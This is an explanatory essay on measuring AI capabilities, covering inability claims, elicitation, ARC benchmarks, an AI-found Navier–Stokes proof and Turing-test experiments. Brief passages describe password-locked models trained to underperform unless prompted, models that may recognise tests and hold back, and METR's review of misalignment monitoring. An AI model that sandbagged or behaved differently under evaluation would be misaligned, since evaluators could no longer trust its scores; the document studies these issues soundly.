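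It takes many failures to show that a model can't do a task. One that succeeds 1% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). By the rule of three, even 300 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 1%. A single wrong answer is even weaker evidence. It may come from an unstable run, an ambiguous question or a program that misread the answer, so *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) recommends looking for weaknesses only across groups of similar items.

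### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, which is what the speaker does with that knowledge. English speakers know the past tense of "swim" but occasionally say "swimmed". They also know the grammar of a sentence with several nested clauses but get lost in it because their memory is limited. By contrast, someone who speaks only English fails to understand Mandarin because they lack the knowledge.

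*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines, starting from two cases in psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists show them objects floating without support, they stare longer than they do at objects resting on a surface. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. To get around this, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Nim's failure is much better evidence of a missing ability than the failure to speak, because the most obvious obstacle was gone.

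Firestone recommends removing such obstacles when comparing people with machines, and describes three ways of doing so in image recognition:

- **Give the machine a human limitation.** Engineers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that people notice nothing but a program calls it a dog. The program reads the exact file, while people see it through a screen and their eyes. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of the programs, the alterations that still fooled them also looked doglike to people, who tended to say "dog" after a brief glimpse.
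- **Give people a machine's limitation.** Programs confidently labelled meaningless patterns as crossword puzzles or bagels, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks past a certain size, when their accuracy suddenly drops. The accuracy of programs declined gradually, but on patches that researchers had selected using people. On patches selected using programs, the programs showed the same sudden drop.

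Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, which people find trivial. The networks learned to tell whether shapes touched, but stayed near chance at telling whether they were the same. Firestone takes this failure as a sign of a real difference between people and the networks, because people had the same two answers to choose from and giving the networks blurrier vision would not have helped. The conclusion applies to networks of that design, which were in use before language models became common, and not to machines in general.

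A comparison can also mislead by scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, a bias that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, people made mistakes even on the easy questions, so a critic who assumed that people would get them all right would have overstated the models' failings.

### What it means for a model to try

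Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. Success under some conditions is not enough by itself, because it is too easy to arrange. In their example, a prompt tells a model to answer 57 to whatever comes next, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it has not added the numbers.

They say that a model "tries" to add if adding is the best explanation of its output, without assuming that the model has intentions. A tester can check this by changing the question. The answer should change when the sum does, such as when 24 replaces 23, but stay the same when only the wording changes, such as when the question asks for "the sum of" the two numbers. The model that was told to say 57 fails the first check. Trying does not guarantee success, since a model that never carries could pass both checks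 and still get many sums wrong.

The tester then discards the outputs that were not attempts and looks at the success rate on the rest. Suppose a model solves only 50 of the 500 word problems, but 440 of its answers are blank or refusals and the other 60 pass both checks. It succeeded on 50 of its 60 attempts, or 83%. This doesn't show that it could solve 83% of all the problems, because it may have attempted only the easy ones. Harding and Sharadin warn against broad conclusions when a model tries on a narrow range of questions. But it would be a mistake to report that the model cannot do word problems.

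The account also separates techniques that affect whether a model tries a task from those that affect whether it succeeds. Worked examples in a prompt help get a model to attempt the intended task, and telling it to write out its steps makes it more likely to succeed when it does attempt it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it try less often, which explains why a cleverly worded request or a little more training can bring the behaviour back.

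That extra training, called fine-tuning, can be a substitute for trying when no prompt works. Strictly speaking, it produces a different model, but Harding and Sharadin count it as indirect evidence about the original if it takes very little computing compared with the original training. They also suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard a capability is to draw out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested this use of fine-tuning on models that were known to have an ability but had been trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability without the password.

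The harder problem is telling whether fine-tuning has recovered an ability or taught a new one. Fifty examples could not teach a model organic chemistry, but they might teach it a simple cipher. Success after fine-tuning is therefore stronger evidence of an existing ability when the skill is broad than when it is narrow. If a model still fails after fine-tuning on good examples, that is better evidence of inability than any number of failed prompts.

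Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a counterexample to their definition, in which training works so well that no prompt could ever get a model to try to write hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. One possible repair is to require that the model be likely to do something that would lead to success.

For a safety claim, it matters who will have access to the model. A perfect filter on a chat service would stop users from getting hate speech, but the model behind the filter could still write it. Someone with a copy of the model could run it without the filter or fine-tune it.

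Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model lacks a capability only if no set of conditions leads to reliable success. Those conditions include every possible prompt and every setting under which the model runs, and a tester can try only a few. The definition clarifies what it means to say that a model can't do something, but evidence can only make that claim more or less likely.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

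In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a study that many readers took as proof of such an inability. Shojaee and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder by adding pieces:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one;
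- checker jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap places;
- river crossing, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together;
- blocks world, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared models that reason at length before they answer, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that do not, such as DeepSeek's V3. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, the accuracy of both fell to zero. They concluded that long reasoning delays the collapse but that the reasoning models eventually run into the same fundamental limitations.

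*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, disputes that conclusion. It objects that some answers were too long for the models to write out. The shortest solution to Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move. At ten tokens a move, the 8,191 moves for 13 disks would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models were allowed. It also objects that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three, six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules, so a model that failed those puzzles had done nothing wrong.

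These objections explain only part of the collapse. The models were already failing at ten disks, which take 1,023 moves and would fit easily within the limit. Shojaee and colleagues also reported that the models wrote less reasoning as they approached the collapse, although they had room for more, and that giving the models the method for Tower of Hanoi did not help. One reasoning model solved the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, almost every time but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11.

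Even so, a fall to zero does not require the ability to break down at a certain size. Suppose that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, however many disks there are, and that a single mistake spoils the answer:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically 0 |

This model is no worse at choosing a move with 15 disks than with five. The number of moves is also a poor measure of how hard each one is. The *Comment* points out that a simple rule gives the next move in Tower of Hanoi, whereas the solver has to search for it in a river crossing. It also reports that models could write a short program that lists the moves for 15 disks. This shows they could state the method, but they may only have remembered it, since it is in many textbooks.

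Later tests helped separate the causes of these failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) let models solve the puzzles in stages. They still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, so the limit on output was not the only cause. But when given only river-crossing puzzles that had a solution, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) then reported a solution to Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The software gave a small model the method, asked it for one move at a time and took repeated votes on each move.

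That success belongs to the model and the software together. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating a model with such elaborate software around it as a new model. The original results still support the narrow claim that the models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions in a single answer, which matters to anyone who needs such answers. They do not support a general claim about the limits of reasoning in these models, let alone about what a system built on them could do.

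### Arguing that a model cannot do something dangerous

Developers sometimes need to make a claim of inability anyway, for example to justify releasing a model. Suppose that a developer wants to show that its model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. It sets up 40 realistic attacks on isolated copies of a network, and decides in advance that a model that completes half of them is dangerous. It then has to make a serious effort to get the model over that line:

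1. It varies the elicitation, trying different instructions and worked examples, and fine-tuning the model so that it no longer refuses.
2. It adds the tools that a real attacker would have, and software that lets the model check its work and try again.
3. It raises the computing budget step by step and sees whether the score levels off.
4. It leaves a margin between the best score and the danger line, for methods that other people may find later.

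The third step can distinguish between two models with the same best score. If tenfold increases in the budget take one model from 5% to 15%, 20% and 20%, its score has levelled off. If they take another from 2.5% to 5%, 10% and 20%, its score is doubling each time, and two more increases could take it past 50%. But a model may recognise that it is being tested or hold back, so its scores can level off below what it can do.

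Recent measurements show how large the margin might have to be. Raising the answer limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens added more than 40 points to the score of Verma's small model. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, higher reasoning effort added about as much to Gemini 4 Carbon's group score on the mathematical and symbolic questions, but very little on the vision questions. A margin based on the vision questions would have been far too small for the mathematical ones. If later methods added 40 points to the score of a model that completed 20% of the attacks, it would complete 60%, well above the threshold.

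A developer that tests more thoroughly can shrink the margin, because it will have found more of the gains itself. It can also limit the claim to a specific period or type of attacker. "Someone with $10,000 and today's tools could not use this model for such an attack" is easier to support than "this model cannot do it".

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Experts sometimes accept a conclusion about safety but not the argument for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such an argument in August in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, is low. It argues, among other things, that severe, undetected misalignment that shows up across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known problems.

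Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

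By Bayes' rule, a method that would probably report a low risk whether or not the risk is low gives little reason to believe that it is. The reviewers' own reason is that models lack a capability, so it needs the kind of support described above, and it will stop holding once models become capable enough. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

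In November, METR did a second review, on the risks of using AI to automate AI research, with access to much more non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

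## Tasks once thought to require general intelligence

A success proves that a system can do a task, at least once. With some tasks, people have drawn a much larger conclusion:

1. Only a generally intelligent system could do this task.
2. This system does it.
3. So this system is generally intelligent.

The argument is valid, meaning its conclusion must be true if both premises are. It is usually easy to check whether the system did the task, but much harder to show that only a generally intelligent system could do it, because nearly all the evidence for that comes from people. A single narrow program that does the task refutes the premise that general intelligence is required.

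### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Newell still argued this in 1973, as Chollet (2019) recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Studies of human players had found that chess involves planning, evaluation, redefining the situation and several kinds of learning, and the assumption was that a chess program would need these abilities too.

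In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched through huge numbers of possible continuations, assuming its opponent would always make the strongest reply, and chose the move that led to the best position. The program could only play chess. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that chess programs substitute "large amounts of computation for understanding" (quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*). According to Chollet, the researchers had learned how to build a chess program but little, if anything, about human thought.

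Newell was right that, in people, chess skill is evidence of general intelligence. A person who plays well must have learned the game, and the ability that let them learn it would have let them learn many other things. Deep Blue's skill came from its engineers, so that skill is evidence of their general intelligence rather than the program's.

### Winograd schemas

In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense meant to be hard to pass by a trick. It uses Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one or two words that change what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a clue that is the same in both sentences, such as word order, points to the right answer only half the time.

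Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, called the test "Google-proof" because they thought no obvious statistics from a large body of text would reliably give the answers. The strongest form of their claim was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly would almost certainly be thinking in the full sense we apply to people. They preferred to defend a weaker claim, that it would be behaving in a way we would say shows thinking in a person. The weaker claim is safer, but it implies nothing about what else the machine can do.

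In a 2016 competition based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, no program did much better than chance. By November 2019, a system based on a language model had reached 90.1% on a standard set of 273 sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that the successful systems had been trained on large amounts of text and then on similar problems. Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the test, co-wrote the paper, which concludes that solving the schemas does not show commonsense reasoning, let alone intelligence.

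Simple word counts had not been enough, but a network trained to predict text can pick up much more complicated patterns. A score of 90% doesn't show whether those patterns amounted to some common sense. The designers' bigger mistake was to believe that a system able to reason with the knowledge in the schemas would also know much outside the test and have a way of learning more.

Others had doubted this from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever techniques for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, thought a smart graduate student could probably work out how to pass the test, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

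### AI-complete problems

Researchers used to call some tasks "AI-complete", meaning that a machine able to do one of them could do everything else AI researchers were trying to achieve. Tasks given this label included understanding language, translation, computer vision and driving. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need.

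In complexity theory, such claims rest on reductions, which are procedures that turn any case of one problem into a case of another, so that a solution to the second gives a solution to the first. Suppose a table records which guests at a party know each other. One problem is to find ten guests who all know each other, and another is to find ten who are all strangers. If we swap every "yes" and "no" in the table, the first problem becomes the second, so a program that finds strangers can also find acquaintances. A problem is NP-complete if its solutions are quick to check and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions has a fast reduction to it. Mathematicians have proved this for many problems, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them.

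Hardly any task on the AI-complete lists was backed by a reduction, a procedure that converts one task into another so that solving the second also solves the first. To show that chess is as hard as translation, for example, someone would need a procedure that turns a sentence into a chess position whose best move reveals the sentence's translation. Most of the tasks had no exact mathematical definition, so nobody could have proved a reduction between them.

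Roman Yampolskiy later proposed a formal definition: a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and every other AI problem can be converted into it quickly. Unrestricted conversation, as in the Turing test, is the most plausible candidate, because a tester can put any other written problem to the machine as a question. But conversation meets the definition only if the machine has to answer every such question as well as a person would. The task is then general by definition, so a tester would have to check many kinds of question to know that the machine had done it.

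Language models now translate routinely, but this ability did not make them able to drive. They did gain many other language skills, so the people who made the lists were right that some of these abilities can appear together. That happened in systems trained on large amounts of varied text, and it doesn't show that any system able to translate must have the other skills.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

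Chollet argues that success at any particular task can't demonstrate intelligence, because developers who know the task in advance can instead produce skill by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. The program OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and then beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

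Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights in the full formula, it is an average over a range of tasks of

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

for reaching a set level of skill. Generalisation difficulty is how much the system has to work out beyond what its experience already contains. If two systems start with little relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at the same game, but one needs ten times as much practice, its score for that game is about a tenth of the other's.

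On this definition, success at a task shows general intelligence only if the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that our loose everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to it.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the colour of the whole row in the second grid. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the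 official test puzzles are not public, so a model can't simply memorise the answers.

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI for years, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 non-public puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, described the result in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) as a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. The higher score cost about $4,560 per puzzle, whereas a person would solve one for roughly $5. OpenAI had also trained the system on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

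The same announcement said that passing ARC-AGI-1 "does not equate to achieving AGI". The system still failed some very easy puzzles. Early tests also suggested it might score under 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but needs longer chains of reasoning.

Later models may have done well partly through practice. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, so that a new puzzle would be close to one the model had already trained on. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of the test, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the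 colours. This shows that the model was familiar with ARC material, but not how much that familiarity raised its score. Once developers know the format of a learning test well enough, the test can end up measuring skill at that kind of puzzle instead of the ability to learn.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether models that solve a puzzle can also use its rule in other ways. Five models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs followed it, make a pair of their own, repair a faulty pair and work backwards from a result. On 400 public puzzles, the models solved 63% to 89% in the usual format but passed all five other tasks on only 21% to 58% of them.

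Part of that drop is expected, because a model has to pass five tasks instead of one. But models also broke rules they had already written correct programs for, which is harder to explain if they had fully learned those rules. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time. Beger and colleagues did not test people on the five tasks, and they ran most of the models at low reasoning effort, so the results don't show how far the models were from human performance. All five models are also older than the leading models of late 2026.

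### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and then win. The score compares the number of actions the system takes with the number that people need, so a system that tries actions at random scores badly.

People had solved every game, but in March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 later got 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9%. ARC Prize's *Results* page shows how widely models differed that autumn:

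| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash matches GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-1 but scores about a third as high as GPT-6.2 on the games in ARC-AGI-3. If a high ARC-AGI-1 score proved a general ability to learn, we would expect the bottom three models to do far better at the games.

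The score also depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It reached 99.9% with software that kept its hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories. According to The Decoder, Chollet's rule is that a company may use general settings available to all its customers, but not software made for the benchmark.

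With the second kind of software, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of the levels. This contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that people would stay more efficient even after models learned to win. The result is strong evidence that the model can learn unfamiliar games of this kind quickly. But the action count starts when the game does, so it leaves out any practice on similar games during training, which Chollet's formula would include as experience.

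ARC Prize does not call the result proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and chance never affects the outcome of an action. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar objection to the whole approach: ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. A broad range of learning tasks would have to include some unlike grid puzzles, such as learning a trade from a colleague.

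### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the speed can become unlimited when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which settles the prize question.

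OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. They ran on an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

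The Navier–Stokes proof establishes the theorem and shows that the whole system, including the people in it, could produce such a proof. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When some agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved others to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used software to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, and they switched to a better version of the model partway through. The agents on this problem wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million each if there were 10,000 agents. One copy of the model, working alone on a normal budget, might never find the proof.

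The result also does not give a success rate. OpenAI started agents on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, then took them off the others once Navier–Stokes looked most promising, so the others cannot fairly be counted as failures. Mathematicians can also accept a very low success rate, because a failed argument wastes only computing time if a checker rejects it. Hospitals and law firms usually have no such checker, and an unnoticed error there can do harm.

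*ARC-AGI-3* argues that current models can automate work where they have enough background knowledge and can get exact feedback on whether they are right. Mathematics meets both conditions. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote the checked version of the proof, was also tested in Epoch AI's study of office work at Epoch, where a manager would have rejected or sent back everything it produced. Its ability in research mathematics evidently did not come with ordinary editorial judgement.

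However, the proof is much better evidence of broad mathematical ability than Deep Blue's chess victory was of broad reasoning. OpenAI did not build the system for this one problem, and language models had been proving results in many areas of mathematics since early summer.

The originality of the work is harder to judge. The agents relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, although human mathematicians build on earlier work too. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on closely related problems with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw their work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

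### Moving the goalposts

The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that each time somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as play good checkers, critics replied "that's not thinking". Supporters of AI call this moving the goalposts, and the charge is sometimes fair, because some critics dismiss a success merely because they now know how the machine did it. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists could explain how they think.

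Chollet answers that the critics were often right to reject the earlier standard, because it rested on a false premise about what the task requires. Deep Blue is the clearest case. If chess required general abilities to plan and learn, the program would have had them outside chess too, and it did not. The critics could cite this as evidence that the standard needed correcting.

The timing of an objection also matters, because an objection raised before a test is solved cannot be an excuse invented afterwards. Hofstadter explained what was wrong with the Winograd schemas eight years before language models solved them, and ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The designers of the schemas changed their minds after models solved the test, but they said so openly and explained which of their assumptions had failed.

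Saying in advance that passing a test would prove nothing is not enough by itself, because someone who says this about every test can never be wrong. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". ARC Prize designs each new version to be hard for current models, so a low score on a new version shows that such tasks exist, but not that they are common. The first version stayed difficult for about five years, while scores on the third rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months. A critic who looks only at the newest unsolved test would miss that change.

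Some specific predictions have failed. In late 2025 ARC Prize stated that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". The Navier–Stokes proof is a discovery in any ordinary sense. ARC Prize could reply that it was not open-ended, because the Clay Institute had set the problem in 2000. ARC Prize now lists open-ended innovation among the subjects for its next tests. To avoid another such dispute, it would have to say beforehand what an AI would need to produce for its work to count as open-ended innovation.

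In the o3 announcement, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Nobody could prove that this is impossible, but a long and serious search that found no such tasks would be good evidence. Short written and visual questions of this kind are already hard to find. Even on the exam by Kelly and colleagues, the best systems answered a larger share of the questions correctly than people did. Longer everyday work tasks of this kind are easier to find. For example, copying a finished article to a website went badly in Epoch AI's early trial.

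## What passing the Turing test shows

The Turing test is based on unrestricted conversation, the most plausible candidate for an AI-complete task. A machine passes if people who question it in writing can't reliably tell it from a person. Language models have now passed several versions of the test, so old arguments about what a pass would mean apply to real results.

### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question "Can machines think?" Turing refused to settle it by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think", because then an opinion poll could decide the answer. The paper instead describes a game in which an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing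 replaced the original question with whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

Typed answers hide a player's looks and voice, while the questions can cover almost any field. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the player answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine that always added instantly and correctly would be easy to identify, so a good player has to imitate human weaknesses too. Turing also accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and do badly at the game for that reason, so failing the test doesn't show that a machine cannot think.

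Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He did not set this as a pass mark. The standard in his original game is how often a man can fool the interrogator, and his paper gives no figure for that. Researchers now usually ask the interrogator to tell one person from one machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator does no better than chance.

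### Four readings of the proposal

What a pass would establish depends on how one reads Turing's proposal:

- as a definition, so that being intelligent consists in being able to pass;
- as a sufficient condition, so that anything that passes is intelligent, though something that fails may be intelligent too;
- as evidence, so that a pass makes intelligence more likely, by an amount that depends on what else could produce a pass;
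- as a replacement, so that we stop asking whether machines think and ask how well they play.

The philosopher Ned Block takes the first reading. In a chapter reproduced in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, he describes Turing's proposal as a behaviourist definition of intelligence, one that refers only to outward behaviour. But Turing allowed that a thinking machine could fail the test, which a definition would rule out. His text fits the last reading better. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* likewise presents the game as a more precise question put in its place. Anyone who cites a pass as proof that a machine thinks goes further, and assumes that passing is a sufficient condition for thinking or at least very strong evidence of it.

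### Jones and Bergen's experiments

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two experiments with five-minute games. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a third experiment with longer games.

Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and then chose which was human. In many earlier tests, the interrogator talked to only one partner and judged whether it was human. A machine can do well in that design just because interrogators tend to answer "human". Making them choose between a person and a machine removes this bias.

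The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the person answering questions. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages.

The basic prompt told a language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. It also gave the model the rules and some recent news. A longer prompt added a persona, a young and rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The experiment also included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the AI system for the human:

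| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators who could only guess would pick the real person about 50% of the time. Against ELIZA, they picked the real person 77% of the time, so they were not guessing throughout. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, they did so only 27% of the time. Without the persona, they identified the person in 64% of games, so GPT-4.5 still met Turing's forecast of at most 70%, about 25 years late.

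Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. They then ran new games, so the 73% is not just the luckiest of many results. It shows what GPT-4.5 could do with a well-chosen prompt, but it doesn't show what the model would do by default.

The figure measures how often people mistook the machine for the human in short written conversations when they knew that one partner was a machine. They received no feedback between rounds, so they had little chance to learn from mistakes. The figure does not estimate how often a chatbot would fool people in ordinary life, where nobody tells them to look for one.

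*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that, by the logic of the test, a machine should never score above 50%. The objection has some merit. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right in 73% of the games against GPT-4.5, so its messages must have differed noticeably from people's. Jones and Bergen reply that people differ too, and one real person might regularly seem more human than another. They add that the human players might have done as well as the model if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old. GPT-4.5 passed in the sense that interrogators could not pick out the person, but it was still distinguishable from the people it played against.

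### Longer games and other judges

Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 15-minute games, in case five minutes was too short to expose a machine. The 205 participants, again from Prolific, played 396 games, and the median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. Interrogators still could not reliably tell the person from GPT-5 or Llama. They took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

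Results from other versions of the test vary. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with one partner, either a person or a model with a persona. Players identified the partner correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when it was a model. Jones and Bergen report that people detected the machine more than 90% of the time in earlier three-party tests with older models.

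In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran much longer games in Finnish. They expected judges to recognise the model, ChatGPT 5.2, because training data contains less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from formal Finnish. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. But every participant was answering another judge's questions at the same time, and the median judge asked only five questions.

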